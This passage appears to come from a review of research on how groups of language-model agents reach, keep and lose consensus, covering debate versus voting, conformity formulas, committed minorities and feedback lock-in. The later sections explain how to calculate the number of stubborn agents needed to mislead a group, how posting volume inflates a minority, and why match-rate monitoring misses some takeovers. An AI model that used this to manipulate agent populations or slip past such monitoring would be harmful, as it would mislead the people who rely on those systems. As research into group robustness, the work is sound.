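*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the benefit of asking several agents from the benefit of letting them talk. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven test sets, then read one another's answers and revised their own. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.1 per cent alone, 76.9 per cent with a majority vote on the first answers, and at most 73.8 per cent after a debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 per cent. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99 per cent with voting and 67 per cent after five rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' answers.

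Their explanation is close to the drift model. Each agent keeps a tally for every answer and chooses answers with probability proportional to their tallies. It adds one to an answer's tally each time a neighbour gives that answer, much as in the Pólya urn. If an agent and its neighbours each have a 60 per cent chance of giving the right answer, 60 per cent of the additions to its tallies will be for the right answer on average, so its expected chance of giving that answer stays at 60 per cent. The model does not favour the right answer over any other.

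For debate to improve a group's answers, something has to make right answers more persuasive than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence tends to accompany correctness. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory in which one strongly supported correct answer raises expected accuracy in the next round. The theories differ mainly on whether agents can recognise a good answer when they read one.

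Voting on first answers fails when no agent knows enough to answer, so the agents need to talk first. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gave four GPT-4.1 agents seven shared facts and one crucial fact each. Before any discussion, their accuracy was 0.8 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for agents that had all the facts.

### The Flag Game

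*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) uses a task of this kind. The software picks one of 28 flags with stripes or triangles and shows each agent a fixed crop that covers a sixteenth of the flag. The prompt states that all the agents are identifying the same flag. At each step, a random speaker sends a random listener a country and a one-sentence reason, and the listener keeps the last eight messages it has received. The software periodically asks every agent which country the flag belongs to.

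The main runs used GPT-4o in groups of 4 to 128, with 40 random starts for each size. A run counts as a consensus if at least 85 per cent of agents name the same country. It counts as split if no country reaches that level but at least two are each named by a quarter of the agents. The paper calls a split polarisation, in the everyday sense.

| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split |
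|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

The ranges show how the results change across Pavlova and Tanaka's 30 variations of the cut-offs, not statistical uncertainty. The percentages are based on 37 runs for the largest groups and 38 for the others, so a single run changes a percentage by almost 3 points. Wrong consensus clearly became rarer as groups grew, falling from at least 10 of 38 runs with four agents to none of 37 with 128, although a true rate of up to about 8 per cent could also produce none. The fall in correct consensus is small enough to be due to chance. The average share of agents with the right answer was highest in groups of 16.

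In one example, the hidden flag was France's. A group of four agents had too little evidence between them, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical stripes.

### Agents that hold to their own evidence

To explain these results, Pavlova and Tanaka added private evidence to the version of the drift model in which listeners copy what they hear. The model has two possible answers, the true country and one rival. Some crops settle an agent on the truth, some on the rival, and the rest leave it undecided. Settled agents, which the paper calls zealots, never change their answer. Undecided agents copy random speakers, sometimes with a slight preference for one answer.

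Let *x* be the share of undecided agents that currently give the true answer, and *s* the share of the whole group that does, zealots included. In a large group, *x* changes at the rate

*dx/dt = a × s × (1 − x) − b × (1 − s) × x*,

where *t* counts population rounds, *a* is the chance that an undecided agent accepts the true answer when it hears it, and *b* is the same chance for the rival. The first term counts undecided agents that switch to the truth, and the second those that switch to the rival. Zealots never switch, but they keep their answer in circulation, so *s* cannot fall to 0 while there are truth zealots or reach 1 while there are rival ones.

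Without zealots or a preference, the two terms cancel and the group settles on one answer by chance alone, as in the naming game. If there are truth zealots but no rival ones, a wrong consensus cannot last, because the zealots keep contradicting it, and the group eventually ends up right. With only rival zealots, the group eventually ends up wrong. When both kinds are present, neither answer can take over, and undecided agents without a preference divide, on average, in proportion to the number of zealots on each side.

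Private evidence can therefore correct a false belief or sustain it. If the flag is Yemen's, which has red, white and black stripes, an agent whose crop includes black will keep saying Yemen, even in a group that has settled on Austria by luck. But an agent that sees only red and white, the colours of Austria's flag, may keep saying Austria and win over undecided agents just as persistently.

Which case arises depends on the size of the group. In the paper's main illustration, about 29 per cent of crops settle an agent on the truth, 16 per cent settle it on the rival, and 55 per cent do neither. These rates imply the following mix of groups:

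| Agents | No zealots | Rival zealots only | Truth zealots only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 16% | 41% | 34% |
| 8 | 1% | 5% | 25% | 69% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 6% | 93% |

Pavlova and Tanaka name the small-group regime after memetic drift, but in this illustration random copying causes fewer wrong answers than misleading evidence does. Given the slight preference for the truth assumed here, four agents with no zealots among them would settle on the rival about 39 per cent of the time. These failures make up about 4 per cent of all four-agent groups, while another 16 per cent go wrong because their only decisive evidence points to the rival. Luck still matters a great deal, mostly through which crops the agents receive.

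In an experiment with Germany's flag, Pavlova and Tanaka replaced one agent's crop in a group of eight with a crop that had led to the right answer in all ten isolated tests. In the game they describe in detail, the share of right answers rose from 25 to 100 per cent. The average gain over ten runs was about 40 percentage points, but it fell to about 17 in groups of 128, even though the researchers again replaced an eighth of the crops.

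The theory is less good at predicting the fall in accuracy among large groups. With fixed odds of each kind of crop, the illustrated version predicts no fall. A peak appears only when the researchers average the predictions over the evidence measured in each run, and it is at 32 agents instead of 16. They also chose the strength of the preference and the overall share of decisive crops so that the predictions would resemble the experimental results, which makes the resemblance weak evidence for the theory.

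The rival zealots are its most doubtful part. Every crop comes from the true flag, so no crop can rule out the right country, and an agent that wrongly insists on Austria is treating a crop that merely fits Austria as proof. Pavlova and Tanaka tested whether agents keep their answers by filling their memories with messages naming a conflicting country. When the crop fitted only one country, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept their answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched. When it fitted several, GPT-4o's answers changed with the messages in its memory. A crop that suggests the wrong country always fits the right one too, so these tests are better evidence that agents will insist on a right answer than that they will insist on a wrong one.

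### Small models that came to accept false claims

Agents in the Flag Game have different evidence, but those in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) could draw only on their shared model and one another's opinions. The eight models studied had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have.

An agent's opinion was its confidence that a claim was true, expressed as a percentage from 00 to 99. Dhayalkar calculated it by averaging all the two-digit answers, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them, instead of sampling one answer at random. Repeating a measurement changed the result by less than half a percentage point, so sampling could not cause drift.

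For each model, Dhayalkar first measured single exchanges, in which an agent saw an assigned opinion as its own previous answer and then read a peer's. The 73,080 measurements, including controls, covered 15 true claims, 15 common myths and 15 uncertain claims. Groups of 12 agents then interacted for eight rounds on one of four networks: a ring, a star, a complete network or a small-world network (mostly local links with a few long ones). Five random starts for each of four claims on each network made 80 groups per model and 640 in all. Only two of the four claims were false: that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use 10 per cent of their brains.

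Dhayalkar also simulated groups of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, using a rule fitted to the single exchanges instead of running the language models. The table gives the average change in a pair's confidence after one exchange, in percentage points, and what the simulated groups came to believe.

| Model | Change, true claims | Change, false claims | Believed the two false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
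| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +22.9 | +24.8 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +10.0 | +9.6 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +6.9 | −2.5 | In 83% of runs |
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.2 | −1.5 | In 88% of runs |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.3 | −7.0 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +18.7 | −8.8 | No |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −8.4 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | +10.7 | −4.0 | No |

The two smallest models became more confident in true and false claims alike, and their simulated groups ended at the same level whether their average confidence started at 30 or 70 per cent. This shift was directional, since random drift would have raised confidence in some groups and lowered it in others, but it rose in nearly every group. It is less certain that the agents came to believe the claims, because they may tend to write high numbers. Asking them how confident they are that each claim is *false* would help to distinguish these explanations.

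Among the models that rejected the false claims, Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2 stayed confident in the true one. In their 12-agent groups, average confidence in the false claims ended at 14, 47 and 35 per cent respectively, so Mistral's groups were nearly undecided. Qwen2.5 3B rejected the false claims mainly because it became less confident in general, and its 12-agent groups also ended up doubting that water expands when it freezes.

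Dhayalkar attributes false consensus to small upward shifts that accumulate over rounds. If every round adds 10 points, a group that starts at 30 per cent reaches certainty after seven rounds. This explanation fits the two smallest models but not Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B. Their average change on false claims was slightly negative, yet their 12-agent groups finished at 73 and 79 per cent. The averages cover 15 myths and every combination of starting opinions, while the groups discussed two myths and moved through only some of those combinations. Dhayalkar recommends testing a model on single exchanges about known false claims before using it in a group, but Qwen and Gemma would both pass a test based only on the average change.

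Some of the movement may have happened without social influence, since agents in the controls also changed their confidence when the prompt only asked them to reconsider. About 41 per cent of Llama's answers fell outside the range between its own opinion and its peer's, but only 3.7 per cent did so in the opposite direction to its movement when alone. Larger models may behave differently, since Yang's Claude and GPT-5.5 groups moved away from false claims.

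### Whether the network matters

In the 12-agent groups, changing the network moved a model's final confidence in the false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. The model clearly mattered more. The network could also have had a modest effect, but there were only ten such groups for each model and network, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for their outcomes. Wording also mattered in simulations with the Qwen2.5 3B rule, where average confidence across all four claims ended at 30 per cent when peers sounded certain and 61 per cent when they sounded unsure.

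The title of Dhayalkar's paper suggests a sharper break with classical theory than the results show. The paper tests DeGroot's averaging rule, which predicts that better connections make a group agree faster and that the average opinion stays where it began if all agents have equal influence. The average moved in the experiments, which contradicts the second prediction but not the one about speed.

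Two other studies suggest that the structure of the network often affects how quickly agents agree more than what they agree on. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge 448 fact-checked claims, combining their opinions with a formula that the researchers supplied. In the best-performing setting, GPT-4o groups needed 5.1 rounds to agree on a ring and 3.4 when every agent was connected to every other. Accuracy rose from 79 to 85 per cent, but the standard errors were as large as 9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. In the naming games that Passaro and colleagues simulated, the same word usually won on every network, but GPT-4o populations chose "tall" when any two agents could meet and mostly chose "short" on the sparsest networks.

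A network's structure can matter more when particular opinions are assigned to agents in particular positions. In a star of 12 agents that average what they hear, the hub's first opinion counts as much as the other 11 together. If researchers place opinions at random, the hub starts out right in some runs and wrong in others, so averaging over many runs hides its influence. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula by which such a star pools about as much information as 3.7 independent agents, while a ring of 12 pools as much as 12. In the paper's simplified model, if agents attend almost entirely to the most prominent source, the equivalent number of independent agents can stay below eight however large the group becomes.

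Experiments that varied which agents held which information also found that position in the network mattered. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025), the share of truthful agents depended more on the network and on where the relevant data were than on the wording of the question. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that, among Gemini 3.5 Flash agents, false information spread faster and further from central agents, while false information from the edge of the network often failed to spread. True information also spread better from the centre.

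## Overturning an established convention

A group's convention, even a bad name or a wrong answer, may survive the agents' ordinary errors but give way to a committed minority, a set of agents that always make the same choice whatever the others do. Once those agents leave, the group may return to the old convention or keep the new one. Researchers have to test resistance to errors, resistance to a committed minority, and persistence after the minority leaves separately, because a convention can pass one of these tests and fail another.

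### Leaving a convention alone

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli gave every agent a record of only successful encounters with one letter, Q or M, and let the game continue. Populations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept whichever letter they started with. Llama 3.1 populations kept M, with minor fluctuations, but abandoned Q for M immediately, which is an exception to the paper's claim that a population adheres to its convention "indefinitely". These results come from only three to ten runs per model.

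Llama 3.1's choices early in the game suggest why Q fails. After two successful encounters with Q, an agent chose M 1.1 per cent of the time, but after two with M it chose Q only 0.1 per cent of the time. If full records gave similar rates, 24 agents would produce a stray M about every two population rounds and a stray Q about every twenty. An agent that had matched on Q and then met an M was also more likely to switch to the other option (94 per cent of the time) than one that had matched on M and then met a Q (84 per cent).

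### How many committed agents it takes

The researchers next started populations in full agreement and introduced committed agents, which always chose the other letter. They counted a convention as overturned once 95 per cent of the encounters in the last three population rounds were matches. For every model except Llama 3, this had to happen within 30 population rounds. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned the convention.

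| Model | Agents | To replace Q with M | To replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

In all three Llama models, M was harder to displace than Q. Their populations also nearly always choose M when they start with empty records. Both results probably occur because the agents respond unevenly to their records, in a way that helps committed agents promoting M and hinders those promoting Q. Switching a Claude population took five committed agents in either direction, which fits how weak the evidence is that Claude populations favour M.

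Smaller minorities left the population using both letters, but some of them might have succeeded with more time. Comparisons between models also need care because Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and their figures come from three runs instead of ten.

A group that never strays from its convention by itself may not be hard to overturn. Llama 3 agents that all agreed on M did not stray from it, yet a single committed Q agent among 24 briefly gave some of them records full of successful encounters with Q. Llama 3.1 agents strayed more often, even without a committed agent, but the population kept returning to M.

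### Thresholds in theory and among people

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) calculated in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* that the threshold in the minimal naming game with two names is about 10 per cent of agents committed to the new name. Below it, encounters with the majority usually erase the new name from an agent's list before it can spread. If 5 per cent of agents are committed, the game's mean-field equations give a balance in which about 89 per cent of all agents still know only the old name. Just below the threshold, about two thirds do. Above the threshold, so many agents know both names and pass on the new one that no such balance exists, and the whole population switches.

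The size of the minority also determines how long the change takes. According to Xie and colleagues, the time grows logarithmically with population size when the minority is above the threshold and exponentially when it is below. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found the same contrast in a broader family of naming games.

The 10 per cent figure depends on the model's rules. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports that the threshold falls to about 7 per cent if only the listener updates its list. Baronchelli's review *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives thresholds between 10 and 40 per cent when individuals differ in how committed they are. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), a single committed individual overturned the convention in a simulated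 population of 327 whose members met in groups and did not always accept the group's agreement.

The usual threshold for people is 25 per cent, from a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes how 194 people in ten groups first agreed on a name for a face. The researchers then added computer-controlled players that kept using another name. These players made up a different share of each group, from 15 to 35 per cent, so the experiment gives only a rough threshold. Claude's 21 per cent is close to the human figure, but the language models ranged from 0 to 67 per cent, so it is unwise to assume that the human threshold applies to them.

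### Rare errors and long waits

A convention can also be overturned without a committed minority, if enough agents happen to err at about the same time. The economist H. Peyton Young modelled this in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). His players usually choose the best response to a sample of recent choices, but occasionally make a mistake. A cluster of mistakes can fill the samples with the rival choice, which then becomes everyone's best response. Because any number of mistakes can occur, the population eventually leaves any convention it settles on. It spends most of its time in the conventions that take the most mistakes to leave, and this share of time approaches 100 per cent as mistakes become rarer.

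A worse convention can outlast a better one. In the stag hunt, suppose that hunters meet in random pairs and that a hare is worth 1.5 instead of 1, still less than the 2 that each gets from a shared stag. Hunting stags is then the better choice only if more than three quarters of the other hunters do it. The stag convention therefore ends if slightly more than a quarter of the hunters chase hares by mistake, while the hare convention ends only if more than three quarters chase stags by mistake. In the long run, the population hunts mostly hares, even though everyone would get more if they all hunted stags.

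This long run may never arrive in practice. If 24 agents each err 1 per cent of the time and a switch requires six errors in the same round, a switch happens about once in 9 million rounds. With 48 agents, where a switch requires twelve errors, it happens about once in 20 trillion. But if each of the 24 agents errs 10 per cent of the time, the average wait is only 36 rounds. Young's theory is thus relevant to small, error-prone groups, while in large, reliable ones a convention can last longer than any actual system will run.

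Payoffs in the naming game don't favour any name, but agents may stray from some names more often than from others. If they stray from Q ten times as often as from M, as Llama 3.1's early choices suggest, then six simultaneous errors are nearly a million times as likely under Q. A modest difference in how reliably agents stick to each name can therefore determine which convention survives.

### Conformity against bias

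*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* most directly studies whether a group returns to its old position. At each step, the software picks one agent, shows it a list of the opinions all the others support, and asks which of two opinions it supports. The agent has no memory and does not see its own previous answer. De Marzo and colleagues tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from gun control to pizza versus pasta.

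They found that a single formula described nearly all the answers. Let *m* be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second. The chance that an agent chooses the first is

*½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]*,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The strength of conformity is β, and *h* is the bias towards the first opinion. An agent is undecided when *m* equals −*h*, because the majority against its bias then exactly offsets the bias.

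If β is 2 and *h* is 0.1, a large group that starts evenly split moves almost entirely to the first opinion. But if more than about 60 per cent start with the second, conformity outweighs the bias and about 97 per cent end up holding it. Such a group can stay opposed to its own bias only if β is greater than 1 and the size of *h* is less than

*√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)*,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is about 0.27 when β is 2 and only about 0.05 when β is 1.2. Agents that conform weakly therefore return to their bias unless it is very slight.

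More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a small Gemini 2.5 model, and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. When Gemma agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to self-identification. When 90 per cent of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. On "renewable energy" versus "fossil fuels", the agents chose renewable energy whatever the starting split.

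To test whether outside pressure had a lasting effect, the researchers added stubborn agents to a group of 50 regular ones and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to its less favoured opinion, and the group kept that opinion after they were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

The number of stubborn agents required depends on the direction of the push. In the example with β at 2 and *h* at 0.1, the paper's equations imply that about 15 stubborn agents would move 50 regular ones away from their bias, while about 6 would bring them back. In the paper's experiments, the group switched opinion when the researchers gradually replaced stubborn supporters of one opinion with supporters of the other, and it switched back when they reversed the process. This contradicts the abstract's claim that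 adversarial agents can shift a population "irreversibly", if the word means that nobody can undo the shift.

The two switches occurred at different points. This pattern, called hysteresis, means the group's opinion depends on which side pushed it last. Part of the gap may be due to slow adjustment, since the researchers allowed only 50 updates, about one per regular agent, before each measurement. The group's opinion stayed changed after they removed the 35 stubborn agents, which is better evidence that the group can stay in either state.

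The formula held at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5 and with five versions of the prompt, but a different wording could move an opinion pair across the limit. The models also answered with little or no written reasoning, which might weaken or strengthen conformity. As in the study of group size, "misalignment" can refer to a group's opinion on a topic such as pizza, so it need not involve a conflict with human values.

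### Campaigns that stop

In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026), 30 agents began with deliberately varied views on a claim rather than an established convention. Each round, every agent read four others' opinions and rewrote its own. One campaign argued for the claim and another against it, and each could send up to 250 messages. The campaigns lasted 25 rounds, followed by eight rounds without messages. A separate model converted the agents' written opinions into scores from −1 (rejection) to 1 (acceptance).

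The populations' opinions changed even without a campaign. Their average score fell by 0.15 on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. The variance fell by between 29 and 45 per cent on each of the eight claims. On the autism claim, the average moved about two fifths as far without a campaign as with both campaigns active.

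Some campaigns had little or no effect. On whether remote work reduces productivity, no campaign moved the average by more than 0.05. On whether social media harms adolescents' mental health, each side alone moved the average by about 0.05, and the two sides together cancelled out. Campaigns for the claims that 5G and genetically modified food are harmful produced small gains that disappeared in the quiet rounds, while the effects of campaigns against those claims lasted. The disappearance of these gains contradicts the paper's statement that the quiet rounds reversed none of the effects. No campaign left opinions more divided than they were in populations without campaigns.

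The language model that wrote the messages sometimes refused to argue the side it was assigned. On the autism claim, 97 per cent of the messages meant to support the claim said it was false. The experiment therefore cannot show how well that population would have resisted a determined misinformation campaign.

Nasim and Fay tested the timing of campaigns on a disputed claim about whether economic growth can be separated from carbon emissions. Supporters gained 0.15 when they spent their budget early and their opponents spent theirs late, but only 0.03 when both spent late. Across all nine combinations of early, late and steady spending, supporters gained 0.042 more when the schedules differed, but the 95 per cent interval, from −0.001 to 0.072, is compatible with no effect. A smaller test on the child mortality claim found a clearer difference of 0.09. In a numerical simulation with the same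 messages, both sides did best by spending late, but speaking last had no such simple advantage with language-model agents.

### One extremist or ten

A single extremist may seem enough to move a whole population. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed extremist agents, instructed never to change their views, in a network of 104 agents discussing a financial crisis. On a seven-point scale, the ordinary agents moved towards the extremists' position by an average of 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten.

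But these figures compare the agents' final answers with a survey taken before any interaction, and the ordinary agents never discussed the crisis without an extremist present. They might have panicked anyway, because the scenario describes mortgage defaults, hidden losses and tightening credit. Results were nearly identical with one extremist and with ten, which could mean that the extremists contributed little or that one extremist's message spread through the whole network. A discussion without extremists would help distinguish these explanations.

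An initial shift can also fade while the extremists remain. In an election scenario with five extremists, ordinary agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had moved 2.46 points after one round but were 0.74 points from their starting position after five rounds. Agents running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 Plus ended 2.7 to 2.8 points from theirs.

In the study's better-controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the same population with and without extremists, in this case agents that always defected. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. Adding the defectors reduced the cooperation rate from 95.4 to 83.0 per cent with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9 to 65.4 per cent with GLM-4.7. With five defectors among 104 agents, their own choices would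 account for only about 4 to 5 percentage points of each decline, so the other agents must also have cooperated less. However, refusing to cooperate with a persistent defector is sensible, and the experiment did not remove the defectors to see whether cooperation recovered.

### Correcting a convention without opening it to manipulation

Anyone who controls all the agents can correct a bad convention by changing every prompt at once. Committed minorities matter when nobody has that control, for example when the agents belong to different companies. Anyone organising such a minority would first need to know which convention the model's responses favour. Among Llama 3.1 agents, a minority that replaced Q with M could leave afterwards, but one that replaced M with Q would probably have to stay, because these populations abandon Q even without a committed minority.

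A threshold depends on how agents respond to one another, not on the minority's motives. Ashery and colleagues therefore describe tipping points as both an opportunity to address global problems and a tool for social control. In the opinion experiments, anyone who can measure β and *h* can calculate how many stubborn agents are needed to correct or mislead a group. A minority can also look larger by posting more often, since the agents respond to the opinions they see.

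Reducing conformity would help a group abandon a bad opinion that its agents do not favour, and would stop a temporary attack from having a lasting effect. But it would not help if the agents favoured the bad opinion, because the group would return to it after every correction.

Strengthening the bias towards a good option protects it more selectively. In the earlier example with 50 regular agents, raising *h* from 0.1 to 0.2 means that it takes about 20 stubborn agents, rather than about 15, to push the regular ones away from the favoured opinion, and only about 2, rather than 6, to bring them back. This works only if developers know in advance which option is good. If the favoured option later turns out to be harmful, the same bias makes it harder to replace.

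Monitoring how often agents match would reveal some attempts to overturn a convention, but it would be least reliable for the conventions that are easiest to overturn. Five committed agents among 24, enough to overturn either convention in a Claude population, would initially cause about 34 per cent of encounters to fail. The single committed agent that overturned Q among 48 Llama 3 agents would initially cause only about 4 per cent to fail. The failures would not show whether the committed agents were correcting a mistake or introducing one.

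## How conventions outlast the agents' memory

Agents in the naming games remember only their last five or ten exchanges, so clearing these records erases whatever name they have settled on. Some names would return anyway because of how the model responds to its records, as M would among Llama 3 agents. But a name that won by chance from three equally likely ones would win again after a restart only a third of the time, unless something outside the records preserved it.

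The agents can preserve a convention themselves if they do not all restart at once. An agent that joins 23 others who all say "vokhg" soon has a record full of "vokhg". New residents of Oberlin picked up the rule about telephone calls in much the same way.

### Files, memories, posts and training text

Many deployed agents also read text that outlasts a conversation. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them every few hours to read and post. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, describes two files that shape their behaviour: SOUL.md, which sets an agent's personality, and SKILL.md, which contains the platform's suggestions.

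If a shared file tells every agent to say "vokhg", the name survives any number of restarts, but one person can end it by editing a line. Even if a committed minority overturned the name among the running agents, the old name would return at the next restart unless someone changed the file. The file's wording probably matters too. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that firm rules in Moltbook's instructions changed agents' behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. The agents' uniform vocabulary stayed the same when the instructions changed, and the paper attributes this uniformity to the underlying models.

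Saved memories are harder to correct because each agent keeps its own. They can also make a convention look firmer than it was. An agent that has heard "vokhg" six times and "hdsad" four times might save only the note "use vokhg", which leaves out how close the counts were.

Public posts can reach agents that never met the original group, though new posts soon push old ones down the page. If developers later train a model on those posts, the convention may enter the model's weights. It could then survive even if somebody deleted every file, memory and post.

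### Text that models learn from and rewrite

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies this last route mathematically, using n-gram models, which predict the next word from how often each word has followed the previous few. The simplest version ignores context and draws every word according to its overall frequency.

Suppose a body of text names the same object in *M* places, and "vokhg" fills *k* of them. In each generation, a model learns how often each name appears, then refills a random fraction α of the places, drawing each name at those frequencies. If "vokhg" fills 30 of 1,000 places and the model refills all 1,000, the next generation contains 30 copies on average, but the actual number typically differs by about five.

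A name that disappears can't return, because this model never produces a name that is missing from its text. As in the voter model, the chance *p* that "vokhg" eventually takes over equals its initial share:

*p = k/M*.

A neutral name with 30 of 1,000 places therefore has a 3 per cent chance of taking over and a 97 per cent chance of dying out.

The replacement rate α affects only how long one name takes to take over. Random change per generation is proportional to α(2 − α), which is 1 when each generation replaces the whole text and about 0.44 when it replaces a quarter. Replacing a quarter therefore slows the process by a factor of about 2.3 rather than four, because chance affects both which old names disappear and which new ones replace them. With two equally common names and 1,000 places, one name takes over after about 1,400 generations with full replacement, or 3,200 with a quarter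 replaced.

These times grow in proportion to *M*. With a million places, the average wait would be more than a million generations of models, so chance alone is very unlikely to replace one common name with another across the whole web. Chance could matter more in a small body of text, such as the documentation of a single software project.

Rare names can disappear quickly however large the text is. A name that occurs only once has about a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in one generation if all the text is replaced, and 19 per cent if a quarter is. Riis also repeatedly replaced text by Arthur Conan Doyle with the output of a model that predicted each word from the previous two. After 12 generations of replacing all the text, 47 per cent of the original vocabulary and 21 per cent of the three-word sequences remained. When Riis replaced half the text each time, 84 per cent of the vocabulary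 and 68 per cent of the sequences remained.

This gap is surprisingly large, because by the formula, 12 generations of half replacement should cause about as much random change as nine of full replacement. But the formula assumes independent draws of single words, which these runs did not use. The runs may also have kept more of the original text than random retention would.

### What selection adds

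Selection occurs when people or software decide which generated text to publish. Suppose that text containing "vokhg" is 10 per cent more likely to be published than text containing a rival name. With full replacement, the odds of finding "vokhg" in a given place then grow by 10 per cent per generation. Its share would rise from 3 per cent to half in about 37 generations, whether the text had a thousand places or a million. With 1,000 places, its chance of taking over would be more than 99 per cent, compared with 3 per cent without selection.

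Riis distinguishes descriptive publication, which reproduces the patterns already in the text, from normative publication, which rewards correctness, quality or novelty. Under descriptive publication, the text eventually contains only patterns that a model with a short context could reproduce. Normative publication can preserve longer structures, such as a valid proof, but a quality test doesn't help choose between equally good names. A program that passes its tests with one variable name will pass them with another, so chance or some unrelated bias can still decide the name.

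Riis also shows that a sufficiently flexible model trained to predict the text will learn its frequencies. If "vokhg" fills 60 per cent of the places, a new model that samples its answers will produce "vokhg" 60 per cent of the time. If the model instead always publishes its most likely answer, "vokhg" will fill every place after one full replacement. A small lead that arose by chance could therefore become permanent much faster than under drift alone.

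The theory leaves out much of what happens on the real web, where people introduce new words, companies filter their training data, and new text often adds to old text without replacing it. If each new name were a random copy of an existing one and nothing disappeared, the text would behave like a Pólya urn, in which each name's share settles toward a fixed value and several names can survive.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

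Chatbots and their users could form a similar loop, in which a model learns users' beliefs, repeats them, and then learns from the people it has influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) predicts that this loop will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. It formally defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. This is narrower than lock-in among naming-game agents, whose name for an object can't be false and may still be replaced.

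In one mathematical model, an AI and *N* − 1 users estimate an unknown number, and all of them keep taking noisy measurements of it. The AI combines the users' estimates, and the users then combine its answer with their own measurements. The users treat the answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count the same evidence twice.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to a user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. One unit of a user's confidence adds λ₁ units to the AI's confidence and then λ₁λ₂ units to each user's. In total, it returns as

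*(N − 1)λ₁λ₂*

units. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, this is a quarter of a unit, so the echo fades and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, four units return, and the echo quadruples each time it goes round. New measurements add confidence at a steady rate, so the growing echo of the earliest ones eventually outweighs them. In the paper's simulations, estimates moved towards the truth when this value was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a false number when it was 1.1.

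So random errors in early measurements determine which number the group settles on. The word "false" may exaggerate the harm, though, because it covers any estimate that isn't exactly right. The early errors of 100 people would partly cancel out, so the group might end up very close to the truth but much too confident. The threshold is also harder to cross in large groups than the formula suggests because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions.

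The general theorem behind this result does not depend on whether the agents are people or AI. The same double counting could occur among language-model agents that add their conclusions to a shared file and later mistake the file for independent confirmation.

### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language, with GPT-4.1 Nano playing both 100 users and an authority they consulted. The authority read all the users' opinions and broadcast a combined one, and the users then revised theirs. The four topics, taken from a Reddit debate forum, included whether population decline would benefit future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for instance, users began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended near 0.9.

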